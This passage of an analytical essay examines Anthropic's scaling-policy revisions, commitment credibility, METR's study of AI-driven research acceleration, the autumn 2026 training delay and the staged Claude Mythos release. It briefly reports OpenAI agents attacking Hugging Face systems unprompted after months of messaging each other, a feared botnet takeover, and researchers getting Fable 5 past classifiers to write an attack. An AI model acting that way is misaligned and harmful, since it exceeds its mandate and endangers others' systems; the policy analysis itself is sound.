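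Karnofsky thought the old policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable target. ASL-3 required many departments to cooperate on filters that sometimes blocked legitimate customers, and they did so because of the public commitment. The higher levels did not motivate people in the same way. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing the company to a similar degree. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

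He also believed that the commitment was putting pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop, at enormous cost, so staff had a strong reason to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. This is a problem for Schelling's solution, because a larger penalty makes a promise more believable but also gives the company more reason to deny that the promise applies. Anthropic could have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, though Karnofsky thought few organisations were both qualified and independent enough to review its work.

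Karnofsky also doubts that a pledge would lead rivals to pause. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In the earlier example, B would then keep training even if it believed A completely, so A would gain nothing from being believed. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone can define them in advance.

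### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Rivals relied on the policy, and Mowshowitz argues that people concerned about safety did too, when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says Anthropic used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

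Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and warned in version 2.0 that it might lower its safeguards if rivals had weaker ones. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic presented this as an emergency exit. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to continue even if it reaches a dangerous threshold before anyone else. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far firmer than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression.

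The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thinks announcing the change early was more honest than waiting until the commitment applied. Neither wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would, but both want it to face consequences for having said so, and Mowshowitz urges people to trust its future commitments less.

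Schelling's argument depends on a penalty for breaking a promise. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. This seems reasonable for any single revision, but if everyone did it, a developer would face almost no penalty for a revision it could defend, and well-informed people can usually defend what they want to do. Nobody could then rely on the developer's next promise when the stakes were high. Karnofsky might answer that the roughly one year of hard work he spent revising the policy was a kind of penalty. But that work fell to staff inside the company, who may do it faster when a valuable model is waiting.

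Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic will keep finding reasons to go ahead, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at real cost. The delay reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) is an early test of this prediction, though six weeks may be too short to settle it.

### GovAI's assessment

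Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had when it could not meet its own standard. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and then used the exception that applied when rivals were careless, which would have tempted it to exaggerate how little risk it was adding. Or it could have openly dropped the commitment and offered something else. They prefer the third option.

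They also identify a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will add more if rivals do so, or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same safeguards, but they differ when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it then stays where it started. This will probably be the usual situation, since developers keep much of their safety work private.

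Williams and Freund think dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would pause. They point out that a pause would have been a credible warning that could push others to act, and that a report admitting high risk would attract much less attention. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, has a related concern that without a fixed threshold that can halt development, danger may rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

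Williams and Freund also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made while giving up little, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for any release above a certain level of ability. These would have been easy to check and would not have depended on rivals. Their absence is some evidence that Anthropic wanted more freedom than the collective problem required.

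### The race to the top

Anthropic's broader defence is what it calls a race to the top, in which a leading developer shows that a safety practice is workable and customers, employees and lawmakers then expect the same from its competitors. The policy is its best evidence that this happens. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same idea.

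Competitors can copy a retreat just as easily. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own commitments, without adding anything like its risk reports. The argument that Anthropic has influence only while its models are among the best also makes it hard for the company ever to stop. By that reasoning, a long pause would always reduce its influence, however dangerous the next model might be.

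In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its calls for caution. The list, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), includes compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Two items concern the Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin objected that version 3.0 abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot show that a model is safe enough. He also said that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework to satisfy state law, and that this framework contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally.

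In a long public reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled several of the other matters better, but defended both frameworks as necessary for flexibility. He then listed decisions that had lost the company money or political favour, including its support for California's law when AI regulation was unpopular, its strict filters on biology, and its delay in releasing Claude Mythos. He argued that these far outweighed Calvin's examples.

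Someone who has seen Anthropic turn down revenue for safety several times can reasonably expect it to do so again, and this kind of trust can work where formal promises fail. But in each of Amodei's examples, Anthropic's leaders made the sacrifice because they thought it was right at the time. A binding promise matters when leaders no longer want to keep it. Amodei's examples are little evidence of what Anthropic would do then, and the revision of the pause commitment is one direct, unfavourable example.

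### Signs of drift in the revisions

Anthropic dates each version of its policy, so outsiders can check whether the revisions relax a standard each time it is about to constrain the company, which would be the first sign of strategic drift.

At least three revisions fit this pattern. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments after completing one round of them late. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the next threshold for AI research, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, with a higher one. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming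 difficult.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said the three-month schedule had made teams rush their tests. It argued that ASL-3 mainly protects against large numbers of people misusing a model, so the few employees who could steal the weights add little to that risk. It had already published the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the research threshold would have required. Karnofsky had also begun pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before that result. These reasons are plausible, and the first two changes were small.

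Some evidence points the other way. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards although it was not sure its model required them, and it kept them in version 3.0. Later revisions have loosened some parts of the policy and tightened others. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly" help to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under version 3.4, a model must be able to replace scarce experts, which is a harder test to meet, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

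The other signs are more favourable. Anthropic acknowledged that it had wrongly assumed its thresholds would be clear, and it changed its plans accordingly. It also responded to some criticism: after readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0, it corrected the wording in version 3.1. There it stated that it could still pause voluntarily, but it did not restore the commitment to pause.

Overall, Anthropic has kept the standards it could meet and revised those it could not. That is sensible for a company choosing what to work on, and it is what Karnofsky means by goals that are ambitious but achievable. It is a poor way to decide whether to continue development, because a dangerous model still needs safeguards when they are hard to build. Version 3.0 is not conclusive evidence of drift, since it was a single large revision with a stated reason, but it did remove the requirement most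 likely to stop the company.

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid about its models once candour no longer meant a pause. This may have happened in November 2026, when Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three leading developers have written down what they might do if a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's current policy lists two situations in which the company promises to delay a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own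 safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when one or more competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown. It is also hard to get strong evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting it about each of three competitors, it would have about a 34% chance of getting it about all three. Even Karnofsky expects these clauses to have little effect either way. Their main use may be to encourage developers to show one another their safety work.

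OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, by contrast, starts with full safeguards. OpenAI may lower them if it can confirm that a rival has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These terms are stricter than those in Anthropic's version 2.0, which did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rival, but they could still allow a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival's rate 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective.

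Google DeepMind made its whole framework conditional. In its 2025 revision, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopt something similar. It did not specify how it would decide that they had not. All three companies have therefore made their strongest safeguards depend partly on competitors, and each could cite the other two as a reason to relax them. OpenAI's terms are the easiest for an outsider to check because the company would have to announce that it was invoking them.

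### What California and New York can enforce

State law now gives some of these documents legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act sets similar requirements from January 1, 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

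These laws make it illegal for a developer to ignore its framework, but they largely let the developer decide what the framework contains. A company in California can make a material change without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. In Schelling's terms, the law adds to the penalty for breaking a promise but adds very little to the penalty for revising it.

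The fines are also small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. The bad publicity and lost trust from an investigation would probably harm it more than the fine, and California law protects employees who report violations. These factors could deter a secret breach, but they apply less to a revision, which is public and lawful.

Anthropic meets the state requirements mainly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, the second document that Calvin criticised, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The state can therefore hold Anthropic to the compliance framework more easily than to the more ambitious policy. This separation is understandable, because a legal duty to meet every ambitious goal would discourage a company from setting any. But it leaves the promises that attract the most public attention largely unenforceable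 by law.

Anthropic could make its policy harder to loosen without freezing it. At present, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could keep the power to tighten a safeguard at once but require the Trust's consent and 90 days' public notice before loosening one. In the example of the two developers, A's gain of 10 from revising might fall to 4, because the delay would give rivals time to catch up and critics time to object. The penalty of 7.5 would then be enough to make the pledge believable, and A could still correct a mistake within three months.

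## Anthropic's research-speed threshold and the training delay of autumn 2026

Giving public notice before loosening a policy helps only if the developer knows in time that it has reached a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached one because it expected AI to double the pace at which its models improve. Five days earlier, outside evaluators had written that Anthropic might have crossed that threshold by mid-July. At the end of the month, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. These events test Quinn's third condition, that feedback arrives before the next step, at a company whose steps were getting faster.

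### What has to double

Zinner explains that under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can reach the threshold for AI research in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think it is close to doing. The other is for progress to double, so that Anthropic achieves in one year what would otherwise have taken two. AI's work, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic must also think that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

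The result depends on what Anthropic compares its progress with. The policy calls for two comparisons, one with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and one with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose its models now gain 19 points a year on some scale and used to gain 10, a ratio of 1.9. If they once gained 12 points a year for a sustained period before AI was much help, the ratio to that period is only about 1.6.

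Doubling progress also takes far more than doubling what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well researchers' methods use that power. Suppose growth in computing power and better methods each now supply one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total from two units to four requires better methods to supply three units instead of one.

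Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same experimental resources takes nine times the labour (three squared). She puts the range at four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. The calculation is rough, but Anthropic's staff had informally estimated that internal models sped them up about twelvefold. If Cotra is roughly right, the work inside a company will have changed greatly by the time its overall progress has doubled.

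### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and warned that its evidence was thin. The report rated the risk from automated research as very low, a conclusion METR agreed with but did not think the report supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

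Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that the company added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the risk from automated research low, but less confidently than before because its models had outgrown its best tests of research tasks. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2.

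The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

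| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic warns in its first share filing that it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes the figure of 1.97 and calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15 |
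| November 9 | Anthropic writes that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold by itself, though it is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expects to build |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, also leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. If it had, it took almost four months to announce this. At twice the earlier pace, four months bring about as much progress as eight did before. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 in that time, so by Quinn's third condition the feedback would have come at least two steps late.

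People at Anthropic noticed the change sooner than the formal statements suggest. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The executives Quinn studied also tended to sense a change before their reporting systems showed it, but they could let a vague concern develop over months because their markets did not speed up in the meantime.

Part of the delay comes from the measurements, because a benchmark score describes a finished model and so reflects research done months earlier. Anthropic tried to allow for this by writing the threshold so that either an observed or an expected doubling would meet it, and in November it relied on an expected one. This is a sensible answer to late feedback, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders cannot examine. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had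 in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was most direct about the decision in its share filing, possibly because companies can be liable for misleading investors there.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR estimated the acceleration as part of a larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

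Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and got different answers depending on the method.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
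| Calculation that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The models had also come close to the maximum on many of the tests. The index alone could not show whether Anthropic had passed its threshold, because these ranges ran from far below it to well above it.

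METR was also tentative in judging that AI caused most of the speedup, guessing that it accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might.

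Anyone relying on public models would have noticed later still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the results from released models could be explained by a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend. Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation, and adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

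### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of how fast its methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

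That is a reasonable concern, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its progress would help anyone trying to do the same. But withholding the details leaves the public with METR's conclusions and only a minority of the reasons for them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding, but readers cannot check it because Anthropic withheld the supporting analysis.

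There are some reasons to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

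Anthropic also cancelled one part of the study midway, METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had reached no conclusion by then, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Still, Intel's history suggests that an outsider learns most about a company's strategy from how it allocates its scarcest resource, and this check would have shown that allocation at Anthropic.

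### The two essays

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the rate at which they improve AI. His first reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could make it advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

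He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believed that researchers could now use the time well, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do in some countries. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

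On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and reported that outside evaluators had started work. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

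Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on better ones. Amodei called this a small first step toward a speed limit and said Anthropic would delay the training run further if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

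Customers kept their access to existing models, and investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose on the news. Investors may value caution, or they may have expected the measures to cost very little.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long such measures would delay more powerful AI (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

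| Measure | What the forecasters assumed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
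| The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week wait causes a net delay of only a few days, largely because staff can keep testing methods on smaller models before the training run begins. They start the run late but from a better position. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of a few days is slightly too low.

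A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. If five models in a row help build their successors, five 14-day waits could add up to 70 days. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. It would be even shorter if Anthropic decided that some improvements did not advance the frontier and so needed no wait.

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who favour a much longer slowdown. They also measure only one benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But the measures are small by Amodei's own standard. He wrote in September that another year or two could make a large difference, and on Lifland's estimates the steps Anthropic has taken on its own gain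 about a month at most.

The waiting period is the more interesting measure from Quinn's point of view. Anthropic had found that it might not learn of an acceleration until after it had happened, and a compulsory gap between finishing a model and building on it allows time for feedback. Fourteen days may be too short, since METR needed eleven weeks to study the acceleration, and OpenAI's agents had been sending each other messages for about two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

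### Steering within the policy or outside it

Anthropic behaved in several ways as Quinn recommended. Its leaders sensed a problem before the figures confirmed it, brought in outsiders, and took limited steps that they could extend or reverse. They called the 14-day wait an experiment. Amodei said no safety or security incident had led to the training delay. Altman, by contrast, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

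A commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend several weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The original November start date and the transfer of staff also suggest that the delay was real, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing Anthropic's training schedule. Anthropic could make the January decision easier to judge by publishing the standard of security and alignment it requires, and then the evidence that it has met that standard.

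The Responsible Scaling Policy played little visible part in the decision. In the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei mentions neither the policy nor the research threshold. He writes that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at that time. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic's written plans are to record all critical AI development, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, do more security research, test alignment systematically and produce further risk reports. Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only if competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful, and nothing suggests that either was true.

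The threshold may still have influenced Anthropic's leaders, because the training run was due to start in the month they decided they had met it. Version 3.1 of the policy also says that Anthropic may pause voluntarily. But the delay depended on those leaders' judgement, so outsiders can infer little from it about what the company would do under different leaders or greater financial pressure. At Intel, a rule about factory capacity had moved the company toward microprocessors before its executives agreed to the change, whereas Anthropic's executives chose to do much more than their rule required.

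The evidence suggests that Anthropic changed course in response to what it learned, and made some sacrifice to do so, but it learned late and the change was small compared with the acceleration it had found. Of the measures announced in November, the waiting period is the most likely to correct these problems, if Anthropic lengthens it and writes it into the policy.

### The argument for a full pause

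Lifland would go much further. He thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement to slow down. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Ortutay (2026) quotes his three reasons in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

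Lifland also worries about China, so their main disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even the year or two Amodei hopes for would use up that lead, unless export controls widened it or China also slowed down. His plan includes both, but Anthropic can't bring about either.

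Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make AI safe. If Amodei is wrong, Anthropic's race to the top also draws other companies into a race toward systems that nobody can control. Amodei accepts that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, but defends staying ahead on the grounds that a leading company has more influence over the others.

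Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who would pause. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion defended Anthropic with an example. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic takes part in the race and 60% when only its rivals do, stopping alone is a bad bet. But if stopping might persuade everyone to slow down, and this would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic should stop if it thinks the chance of persuading them is above 57%. Few people would put the chance that high for one company acting alone. The calculation applies much less to Lifland's proposal, in which governments would stop the rivals too.

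Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research. Regulators could apply such a cap before anyone agreed on how dangerous the models were, whereas Anthropic and METR, even with the same private data, could not be certain whether one threshold had been crossed in July.

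## The staged release of Claude Mythos, and failures that cannot be undone

A developer that cannot measure a danger exactly can still limit how many people are exposed while it learns more. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public. It had taken a small step to find out whether it could safely take a large one, much as Quinn advised. Economists have found that such a step can be very valuable when failure costs only money, but can do more harm than good when failure is permanent.

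### From selected organisations to the general public

While Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview, early signs of the model's ability worried the company enough to add a 24-hour safety review before most staff could use it. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff found it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without human help.

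Anthropic announced the restricted release on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain important software access to the model for defensive use only. Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it hoped to release similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this, so the restriction depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, as the training delay in November had.

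The restricted release gave Anthropic information and also allowed time for repairs. The company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also learned that people could not fix flaws nearly as fast as the model found them. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. They had fixed 75 of them, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

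The number of flaws found was weaker evidence of the model's ability than it appeared, because Anthropic had also offered participants free use worth up to $100 million. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at writing attacks. But Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws than earlier models would have been with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A company that gives a pilot far more money and attention than usual can easily credit the product with results that came from the extra money.

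The pilot was also less contained than Anthropic intended. Members of a private online chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later.

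Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

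Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners with fewer restrictions. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

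Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write a demonstration attack. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

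### What a small step is worth

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business step later, once the company knows more. Suppose a pilot costs 10 and scaling up costs another 100. Scaling up brings in 200 if the product is sound and nothing if it is not, with even odds. A company that commits to both stages at the start spends 110 and gets back 100 on average, so it expects to lose 10.

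Now suppose the company waits for the pilot's result, which always shows whether the product is sound. Half the time it stops after losing 10, and half the time it scales up and ends 90 ahead. Its average gain is 40, so the freedom to stop is worth 50.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar case for waiting in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with even odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, a factory built today is worth $600 more than it costs, so the usual rule is to build it. But the option to wait a year, and build only if the price rises, is worth $773 today, and an investor who builds at once gives it up. Dixit and Pindyck concluded that an investment that cannot be undone should be worth more than its cost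 by at least the value of being able to wait.

This supports Quinn's advice to delay commitments that a company cannot reverse. But both calculations assume that the company will stop after bad news, and Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that companies often don't. Someone who holds an option on a share cannot influence the share's price, and the option expires on a fixed date, but a manager running a pilot can always try another customer or another technical fix. A bad result therefore never quite proves that the project has failed, and the company keeps funding it even if it has no sunk costs to justify.

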